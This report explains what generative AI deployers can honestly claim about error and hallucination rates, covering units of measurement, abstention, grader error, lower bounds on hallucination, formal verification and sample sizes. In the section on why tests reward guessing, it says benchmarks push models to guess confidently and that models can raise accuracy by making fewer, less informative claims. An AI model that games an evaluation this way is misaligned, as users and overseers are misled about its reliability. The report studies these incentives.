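# What deployers can honestly promise about the error rates of generative AI products

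## What does a stated error rate say, and who is making the promise?

Generative AI products produce text, code or other content in answer to a request. They include chatbots, search engines that answer in prose, tools that summarise documents, and agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip or repairing a program. All of them are sometimes wrong. The best-known kind of error is the hallucination, which is output that presents something false or unsupported as fact. Companies use advertisements, contracts, release notes and the small print under the chat box to make claims about how often their products make errors. Customers, regulators and courts then have to work out what those claims mean.

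An error rate is the number of errors divided by a count of something else, over some set of uses. Companies often don't say what they divided by or which uses they counted, so they could truthfully report an error rate of 1% or 20% for the same product.

### The supply chain

The developer is the company that trains a large language model, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots. The deployer is the company that offers customers a product built on the model, such as a software firm that sells a contract-review assistant. A law firm that subscribes to the assistant is the business customer, and the lawyer who types in a question is the end user. One party can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, and a person who subscribes to ChatGPT at home is both customer and end user.

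Other sources use these words differently. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines "deployer" more narrowly than this report does. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that puts a system on the market under its own name is a "provider", and one that builds its system around a model, its own or somebody else's, is a "downstream provider". Under the Act, the software firm in the example is a provider and the law firm is the deployer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on the testing of a new model, uses "developers" to mean the outside companies that build on OpenAI's models and have end users of their own. This report calls those companies deployers.

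The developer usually produces the error figures, but the deployer makes the promise to the customer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the announcement of a later model, reported that 93.9% of ChatGPT answers were free of errors when the model could search the web, and 88.0% when it could not. The share of answers with an error therefore roughly doubles without search, from 6.1% to 12.0%. OpenAI noted that many requests that reach its models through other companies' software do not use browsing. If a deployer leaves search off and quotes the 93.9%, it is quoting a figure for a setup it does not offer. Even with search on, OpenAI's test did not include the deployer's instructions to the model, its documents or its customers.

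### Why errors in open-ended output are hard to count

A machine that sorts letters by postcode is easy to score because each letter has one right answer. Open-ended output doesn't, and two good summaries of the same contract may share hardly a sentence. Graders therefore usually break a response into claims, small statements they can check one at a time, and compare each claim with evidence.

An error rate can measure departures from the truth or from a source. These differ when a summary faithfully repeats a mistake in the original, or when a chatbot adds a true fact that the original lacks. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed eight systems that look up passages of law and have a language model write an answer from them. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence either contradicted it or failed to support it, and gave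 a stricter rate for contradicted claims alone. One system, which paired GPT-5 with a search tool over the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had at least one hallucinated claim in 36.2% of its answers, or 5.3% on the strict count. The definition alone can therefore change a rate a lot, although the strict figures need some caution because for several of the other systems they are higher than the ordinary ones, which should be impossible if contradicted claims are simply a subset of hallucinated ones.

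Evaluators cannot always tell whether a claim is correct. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) evaluated 85,022 claims and found that 77,293 were supported, 5,540 were hallucinated and 2,189 could not be settled for lack of evidence. The error rate is 6.5% if the unsettled claims count as correct and 9.1% if they count as errors.

Omissions are even harder to detect. A summary of a lease that leaves out the break clause may contain no false statement, and would then pass a claim-by-claim check. Measuring accuracy this way also creates an incentive to leave information out. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination over several turns of conversation, warns that a model can raise its accuracy by making fewer and less informative claims.

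Errors also vary in severity, which a plain count doesn't show. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorted 59 groups of confirmed errors in answers about heart disease by type. Of these groups, 42% involved wrong numeric thresholds, and another 24% involved misstatements of the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only 10% involved invented attributions, which the paper ranks as the most clinically dangerous type.

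Li, Yi and Chen (2026), in *Accuracy paradox*, go further and argue that factual accuracy is too narrow a measure of hallucination, since an answer can also mislead by oversimplifying, flattering the user or suggesting a consensus that does not exist. They are probably right about the harms, but it is hard to see how a deployer could state a rate of flattery that a customer could check, so promises about errors tend to cover only factual ones. Even for these, the meaning of "accurate" is disputed in a 2026 proposal by the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency.

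### What has to stand beside the number

The unit comes first, because it makes the largest difference. Take an invented product in which 1% of claims are wrong and each response contains 20 claims. If errors strike claims independently of one another, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%. So about 18% of responses contain an error:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 0.18

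If each response contains 20 claims and errors are independent, a product that is "99% accurate" per claim will have at least one error in nearly one response out of five. If each response were instead either entirely right or entirely wrong, only 1% of responses would contain errors. If no response had more than one error, the figure would be 20%.

Real systems can come close to the invented one. On the GDPR questions that Das and colleagues used, the best performer was a system combining GPT-5 with keyword search. It averaged 17.9 claims per answer and had an average claim-level error rate of 1.5%. The formula predicts errors in about 24% of answers, and the actual share was 20.1% (30 of 149). The errors did bunch somewhat, as half of those 30 answers had more than one.

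A developer may publish claim-level and response-level error rates on the same day. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave a claim-level hallucination rate below 1% in five fields, including law and tax, with browsing on. The launch announcement implied errors in 6.1% of answers. The two figures cover different prompts as well as different units. OpenAI wrote that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level ones because most responses contain many claims.

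Two similar rates can also measure different things. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, for one GPT-5 model, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses contained a major error. The claim figure includes minor errors. At roughly seven and a half claims per response, about 29% of responses would contain an error of some size if errors were independent. The true share is lower, but the chart doesn't show by how much.

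The individual claim may be the wrong unit for measuring the error rates of code and agents. *HalluHard* grades code by the whole response, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the context. A customer of an agent that books travel would care about the share of trips that go wrong.

Even a low error rate produces many errors at high volume. If a deployer reduces errors to one in 100,000 responses and the product gives 10 million responses a day, 100 of them will be wrong each day, or about 36,500 a year. A single user may never see an error, but the deployer's legal department will have to deal with some.

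An error rate depends on whether it counts the questions a system declined to answer, known as abstentions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. o4-mini was wrong nearly three times as often, although the two models' accuracy was almost equal.

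Researchers do not agree on what to divide those errors by. *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the denominator in one of its rates. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) divides confident wrong answers by all failures to answer correctly, refusals included. Applied to the SimpleQA figures, these choices give:

| Errors as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
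| questions the model attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions it did not get right | 33% | 99% |

A deployer could advertise the figure in each row as "the hallucination rate". Customers deciding how far to trust an answer on the screen need the figure in the second row. The first row's figure suits customers who want to know how often the product will mislead somebody, but a deployer could reduce it to zero by making the product refuse every request.

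The set of uses tested matters as much. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 system cards used prompts that OpenAI described as representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, used three deliberately hard sets of prompts and warned that the results do not reflect how common errors are in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and gave a similar warning. Rates from the two kinds of test should be reported separately. The choice of questions can matter a great deal even within one narrow field. Das and colleagues found that the keyword-search system with GPT-5 hallucinated claims in 8.3% of answers on one set of questions about a French-language civil code, and in 33.8% on another set that a legal expert wrote.

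Developers often use another AI model to check claims because checking thousands by hand is slow, but this grader can be wrong. In the GPT-5 tests, human reviewers agreed with the AI grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the error rates being measured. A grader can also flag errors that aren't there. In the cardiology audit, 284 of the 606 errors the automatic checker flagged were real hallucinations, 235 were the checker's own mistakes, and 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. An audit of flagged claims cannot show which errors the checker missed.

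Finally, an error rate applies to a particular version of a product, and the product's name may not identify that version. In August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while Codex, its coding tool, kept using the July versions under the same names. The rate is also specific to the settings used in testing. OpenAI ran its GPT-5.2 tests at the highest available reasoning effort, which a deployer may decline to pay for.

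### Five kinds of assurance

A company can attach the same percentage to quite different commitments.

The most common kind of claim about error rates is a reported measurement. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* reports that the model produced "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT‑5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts". This commits the company to the fact that somebody ran the test and got that result, and the company should hold the evidence. It has promised nothing about the next answer. Nor does the reader learn the error rate here, since a fall from 20% to 9.5% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.095% are both reductions of 52.5%.

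A statistical guarantee is a promise about future answers. A deployer might write, "On questions like those we calibrated on, at least 95% of the answers we show will, on average, contain no unsupported claim." Conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold using examples with known correct and incorrect outputs, can support such a guarantee. The deployer is then vouching for both a mathematical result and its assumption that future questions resemble the calibration questions in the relevant way. Because the 95% is an average over all questions, the product could meet it and still do badly on one topic, such as tax.

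A company that gives a warranty takes on a legal obligation. A contract might read, "The Supplier warrants that the Assistant will state the notice period of every contract correctly." If the assistant gets one wrong, the buyer has a remedy, such as a refund or damages, and good test results alone do not cure the breach. A supplier can honestly give this warranty while expecting occasional failures if it is willing and able to pay for them and does not present the warranty as a prediction.

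A service-level agreement, or SLA, sets a measured level of service and a payment for missing it: "If more than 2% of a monthly sample of 500 answers contain an error, the Customer receives a credit of 10% of that month's fee." The deployer commits to measuring the error rate as well as paying the credit. The credit depends on the fee, not the harm, so a customer who pays $1,000 a month would get $100 whether the wrong answers led to an hour of checking or a lawsuit.

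A disclaimer admits that errors occur but doesn't promise how rare they will be. OpenAI ended its account of GPT-5.2's factual accuracy with one: "For anything critical, double check its answers." This leaves the checking to the reader, and it would apply equally to a product that was wrong once in a million answers and to one that was wrong once in three.

Which of these a person sees depends on their place in the supply chain. A business customer can negotiate warranties and SLAs, but the lawyer using the product may never see them. A user of a free chatbot mostly sees the measurement and the disclaimer, sometimes a few lines apart on the same page, as with GPT-5.2.

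## Can any generative AI product promise never to be wrong?

The strongest promise a deployer could make is an error rate of zero. Nobody knows how to keep that promise for a product that gives free-text answers to whatever people ask. The two mathematical results that people often cite don't prove that nobody ever will. A product can avoid many false statements by answering fewer questions, and for a few narrow kinds of output, a program can check every answer and block the bad ones.

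### Why a model trained on perfect data still makes things up

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model, partly so that it follows instructions and makes fewer false statements. The best-known lower bound on hallucination applies to the base model.

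*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this bound for arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which no rule lets you work out from other facts. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523 isn't arbitrary, because it follows from the rules of arithmetic.

Suppose the training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, all of them correct. Einstein's comes up often, while other people's come up once, perhaps in an obituary. The share of statements about people who appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next birthday statement will concern somebody the text has never mentioned. If you remove one statement at random, its subject is missing from the rest exactly when that person appeared only once. So if 20% of the statements are about people who appear only once, about 20% of new statements will concern new people.

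A base model learns to imitate this text, so about 20% of the birthdays it produces will also belong to people it has no information about. Each of those birthdays has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The argument holds only if the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they predict a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes models towards a weak form of calibration, because a model that gave some large group of statements too much or too little probability could improve its training score by rescaling those probabilities.

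In September 2025, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues extended the argument to errors of every kind. Their paper, the research behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, showed that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Their argument uses a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model classifies an item as valid if it gives the item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors.

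This classifier can fail by passing an error. Every error it passes has more than 1/|E| of the model's probability, so if it passes 10% of all errors, the model must produce those errors more than 10% of the time. It can also fail by rejecting a valid statement, which happens when the model gives that statement a low probability. Calibration means that low-probability statements make up about the same share of the model's output as of real text. Valid statements can fill at most |V|/|E| of that share, and errors must fill the rest. Adding the two together gives:

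error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures the model's miscalibration. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of failure affects only half of the test. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, |V|/|E| is tiny, so a calibrated model's error rate is at least about twice its classification error rate. For birthdays that never appeared in training, no classifier can do better than chance on this test, and the model will nearly always be wrong.

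For arbitrary facts, the 2025 paper gives a version that allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". With N training examples, a share s of them one-offs, and |E| wrong answers to each question, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million training examples about birthdays, 20% of them one-offs, and perfect calibration, the second term is 0.55 percentage points and the third is 1.46, so the model is wrong at least 18.0% of the time. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model is wrong at most 20.1% of the time, so the bound is fairly tight here. With only 100,000 examples, the third term grows to 33 points and the bound falls below zero, which makes it uninformative.

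### What the bound leaves open

The 18.0% figure is for a base model completing birthdays, not a forecast for any product. Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. They found no statistical reason for a model to be wrong about facts that appear several times in its training data, and they expected most published articles to appear that often. Models have still invented many references, so those errors need another explanation, such as a model being too small to store everything.

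A better model fixes some other errors. In the 2025 paper's tests, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and got 1. A better model would not by itself fix errors copied from false training text.

The bound also rests on an odd definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents can contain. By that definition, the paper explains, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. Such a statement could still be true, and a customer would then have no reason to complain about it.

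Most importantly, the bound applies to calibrated models. Deployers mostly sell post-trained models, and post-training tends to make models less calibrated, so a deployer that cites the bound to excuse its chatbot's mistakes is citing a theorem about a different kind of model.

### The argument from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a broader conclusion with a different argument. It defines a language model as any computer program that takes a prompt and always returns an output, and assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct output.

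Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all possible prompts. They then define the correct outputs so that the one for prompt 1 differs from what model 1 returns, the one for prompt 2 differs from what model 2 returns, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one prompt. If the correct output for each prompt instead differs from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many prompts.

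The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers to contradict the model's. It shows that for any model there is some set of correct answers that the model gets wrong. It does not show that these are the correct answers to questions people ask. There are also functions a pocket calculator can't compute, but that doesn't make its addition less reliable. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so the result applies there too. The result does rule out a system that can learn every computable function, but no deployer needs to promise that.

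A model can also fail on infinitely many prompts without failing often. If it failed only on prompts longer than a million words, hardly any user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title. DeepSeek has told an Italian regulator that it cannot fully prevent errors. That fairly describes today's general chatbots, but neither proof establishes it.

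### Saying "I don't know"

A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. The 2025 paper describes one that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It answers the questions it can look up or compute, says "I don't know" to the rest, and makes no errors as long as the database is correct.

The same trick works in the birthday example. A model that answered only about people it had seen in training would make no errors and would decline about 20% of the questions. It would avoid the bound by being miscalibrated by about 20 points, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text.

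For a general chatbot, the loss of usefulness from abstaining is harder to work out, because the system has to identify which of its answers are doubtful. On the SimpleQA questions described earlier, gpt-5-thinking-mini still made many errors even though it declined to answer about half of them. Abstention also doesn't prevent errors in answers to which the system assigns high confidence, such as a popular misconception that appears thousands of times in the training text. In a long answer, the system can leave out only the doubtful claims, and conformal methods offer a way to set the threshold for doing so, but this brings back the problem of omissions.

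### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. A random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. The 2025 paper looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader to score answers from 1 to 10, and its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

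Developers compete on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to train models that guess. A deployer that picks the top model on an accuracy leaderboard may get one trained this way. Adding web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty whenever the search finds no answer.

The paper proposes adding a confidence target to the instructions of existing tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses points. For a target t, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then scores an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points by answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 75% gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula).

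Applying these penalties to the two models' SimpleQA results gives the following scores per 100 questions:

| Confidence target | Penalty per wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 50% | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 75% | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 90% | 9 | −212 | −651 |

The older o4-mini scores higher only when wrong answers carry no penalty. Neither model was told about a penalty, and both might have abstained more if they had been. Still, for a customer who prefers no answer to one that is less than 50% likely to be right, both models would have done better to decline every question.

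### Proofs that a machine can check

Some outputs don't depend on the model's judgement, because a separate program can check them. The clearest case is a claim and proof written in a formal language, where a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq accepts the proof only if every step follows. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a language model writing such a proof can invent steps without doing harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

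In October 2026 Anthropic and the startup Theorem applied formal verification to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, small test programs that feed data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed internal check. Ordinary testing could not establish this, because there are more possible inputs of 100 bytes than atoms in the observable universe.

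The guarantee holds only for single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes x86 processors as much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. Leip's project published a proof about a complete x86 program the same month.

The guarantee also covers only crashes. An image library could return the wrong picture for every file and still satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such mistakes, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

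A checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for the formal-methods firm Runtime Verification, explain that a checker cannot establish whether the mathematical model matches the real program, or whether the specification (the formal statement of what the program should do) matches what people want. In an example they cite from the benchmark FaithformBench, researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). The translator wrote the step in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

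AI models often seem to write formal statements that compile but don't match the original meaning. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that got 89.5% of its formal statements of graduate-level mathematics to compile, while only 60.5% were faithful to the original. A deployer that lets the same model write the program, the specification and the proof could therefore end up with a valid proof that the program meets the wrong specification.

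The risk is smallest when the claim is short and everybody agrees on its wording. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, for which Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Readers can accept the proof without reading every line if they trust the checker and confirm that the final statement is Fermat's. Anthropic used a comparison tool to match that statement against the version in Lean's standard mathematics library.

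Commercial software rarely has a specification that short, and companies tend to announce more than they have proved. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a project to formally verify all the core components of one of its products, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Cody Gunton later described known limits of that work and other, recently discovered gaps. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, suggests replacing the phrase "formally verified software" with a statement of which properties of which system have been verified. A deployer could do the same and make a promise of zero errors that can be true, such as "We have proved that this parser does not crash on inputs under 64 MB, under the following conditions."

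Formal verification can only check properties that someone can state formally, a point Wayne (2026) makes about software design in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary or a helpful reply to a complaint, so the method can't verify either.

### Exact quotation

A much simpler check works for quotations. Before showing an answer, the product can search the source document for every passage in quotation marks and remove any that doesn't appear there word for word. Kalai and Vempala make the general point that if a program can detect a mistake by comparing the output with a source text, it can filter that output out, so there is no clear statistical argument that such mistakes must occur.

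A deployer that runs this check can promise that the quoted words appear in the document, but not that the document is true or up to date, or that the quotation is fair. A lease might say, "After the tenth year, the tenant may end this lease on six months' notice." A chatbot that leaves out "After the tenth year" would pass the check and mislead the tenant. The check also doesn't cover the model's own sentences around the quotation, which users often read first.

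### Rule-based checks and the "up to 99%" claim

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a product that falls between proof and ordinary testing. The product, Automated Reasoning checks, compares a chatbot's answers with a set of logical rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) explains that customers create the rules from their own documents and test them with sample questions and answers. An airline, for example, might encode its refund policy and have the product check each answer about refunds against it.

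AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still advertised "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026.

The two parts of the 2025 claim are hard to reconcile, since a proof has no 1% failure rate. The explanation is probably that logic covers only part of the process. The company's documents must first be translated into rules, and the chatbot's English into statements that the rules can test, and either translation can be wrong. If the airline's policy allows refunds for 14 days but the encoded rule allows 30, the check will approve a wrong answer even though its logic is valid.

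The number is also hard to use. "Up to" sets only a maximum, so a customer who gets 80% accuracy has no grounds for complaint. And "detecting correct responses" doesn't necessarily mean that approved responses are correct. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. A checker that approves 99% of the right answers approves 891 of them. If it also approves half of the 100 wrong answers, 50 of the 941 approved answers are wrong, or about one in 19, even though the checker detected 99% of the correct responses.

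AWS could defensibly promise that an approved answer is consistent with the rules as the customer encoded them, provided that the answer was translated correctly. That promise would be useful for questions about eligibility, deadlines or limits, which often have definite rules. HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), a repost of an AWS article, acknowledges that the method can't handle ambiguous situations and doesn't suit subjective decisions that need human judgement. A bank could use it to check a chatbot's statement about the income limit for a loan, but not its opinion that the loan is a good idea.

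## How much testing does a claimed error rate need?

Proof checkers can't grade a chatbot's free-text answers, so a deployer has to review a sample of outputs to estimate the error rate. Reviewing 2,000 answers is enough to support a claim that roughly 2% contain an error. To claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 contain an error, the deployer has to review at least 300,000 answers. An AI grader can't do that reviewing alone if it flags even a few correct answers as errors.

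### Confidence intervals

In the test of GDPR questions described earlier, Das and colleagues found errors in 30 of the best system's 149 answers, or 20.1%. Another 149 questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured rate, calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true rate in 95% of samples.

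Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that AI developers printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be chance, and urged them to report the standard error. With p as the measured rate and n as the number of outputs:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

For the GDPR system this gives 13.7% to 26.6%. Because of the square root, halving the width takes four times as many answers.

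The formula is unreliable at low error rates, which are the ones companies most want to advertise. If a reviewer finds no errors, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which implies that the product is certainly perfect. But a product that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing 100 outputs without an error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, averaged over products with true error rates from 0% to 100%.

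Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which has a slightly longer formula but gives sensible results near zero, or a Bayesian equivalent. For the GDPR system, the Wilson interval is 14.5% to 27.3%. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in practice. However, it always captures the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, and a company making a public promise may prefer to err in that direction.

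### One error in 100,000

Suppose a deployer reviews n outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the outputs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a deployer that finds no errors in 300 outputs can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If it finds none in 3,000, it can say with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule to bound the risk of a side effect that no patient in their trials had.

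Some companies have claimed far lower rates. Pieces Technologies advertised fewer than one error per 100,000 for its AI summaries of hospital patients' records. Setting 3/n equal to 1/100,000 gives n = 300,000. Each error the reviewers find raises the number:

| Errors found | Outputs needed for a 95% bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,051,000 |

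At five minutes per output, 300,000 reviews would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of one person's full-time work.

The deployer has to choose the sample size before it starts. Suppose it plans 300,000 reviews, finds one error, and carries on to 474,000 without finding another. It has given itself two chances to pass, so it can't rely on the table, even though the table seems to allow the claim. Under this procedure, a product whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

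Even a product that is better than claimed can fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 200,000, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of producing 300,000 outputs without an error. At 1 in a million, the chance is 74%. A deployer should therefore claim a limit well above the rate it expects. This can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that if the true rate is 5%, it takes 5,711 observations to get an expected upper bound of 5.5%, but only 312 to get one of 7.5%.

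### Samples that are smaller than they look

These calculations assume independent outputs. Suppose a deployer picks 1,000 contracts and asks 300 questions about each. If the product misreads a badly scanned contract, it may get most of that contract's questions wrong. In the extreme case, all 300 answers about a contract are right or wrong together, and the deployer has only 1,000 independent observations. Finding no errors would then support a bound of 3 in 1,000.

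Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error three times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. Miller corrects for this with a formula that includes the correlations within each group, but Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are also unreliable in small tests. A deployer can mostly avoid the problem by drawing outputs one at a time, at random, from all those the product generated over some period. The deployer should draw whole answers even when reporting a rate per claim, because claims in the same answer tend to be wrong together.

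Repeated runs are useful but don't replace new questions. A generative product can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In an example where some questions are much harder than others, two runs cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the tester happened to choose. A thousand questions asked 300 times each therefore give a less precise estimate than 300,000 different questions.

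The choice of questions also limits what the deployer can claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty interval for the wider population is larger because it has to allow for questions the test left out. If a deployer's staff pick the prompts by hand, the deployer can report the score on those prompts but has no statistical basis for a claim about accuracy on customers' questions.

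Reusing test questions during development causes a further bias. Suppose a deployer tries 20 versions of its instructions to the model, each with a true error rate of 2%, and tests each on a fresh sample of 200 outputs. There is a 30% chance that at least one version will show no errors. If the deployer ships that version and applies the rule of three, it will falsely claim a rate below 1.5%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls failing to separate tuning data from final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and keeping 20–30% for the final result. With 1,000 questions, that leaves 200 to 300 for the final test, so even a perfect score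 gives an upper bound of only 1% to 1.5%.

A deployer may reasonably count only severe errors, but someone then has to decide which errors are severe. In the 1-in-100,000 test, reclassifying a single error as minor cuts the required sample from 474,000 to 300,000. The deployer should therefore define "severe" before the test and have the errors classified by people who don't know the current count. Each category of output also needs its own bound. If 1% of the 300,000 outputs are in Spanish and none of those has an error, the bound for Spanish is 1 in 1,000.

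### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

This section has so far assumed that reviewers catch every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero side effects how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to tests of AI products. Graders also flag correct outputs as errors, as the cardiology audit showed.

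Two numbers describe these failures. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it passes. The observed rate mixes real errors with false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for the true rate p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

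Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 3% of outputs. The true error rate is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. Out of 10,000 outputs, about 253 contain errors, and the grader catches 202 of them. It also flags 97 correct outputs, so about a third of its flags are false alarms. With this grader, the flagged share overstates the error rate of any product that is wrong less than 4.8% of the time and understates it for worse ones. Deployers with good products therefore benefit from making the correction, because it lowers the error rate they report.

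The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small group of 32 uninfected people, where a single false positive lowered the corrected rate from 5.7% to 2.4%.

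If the observed rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it usually means the specificity figure doesn't apply to these outputs.

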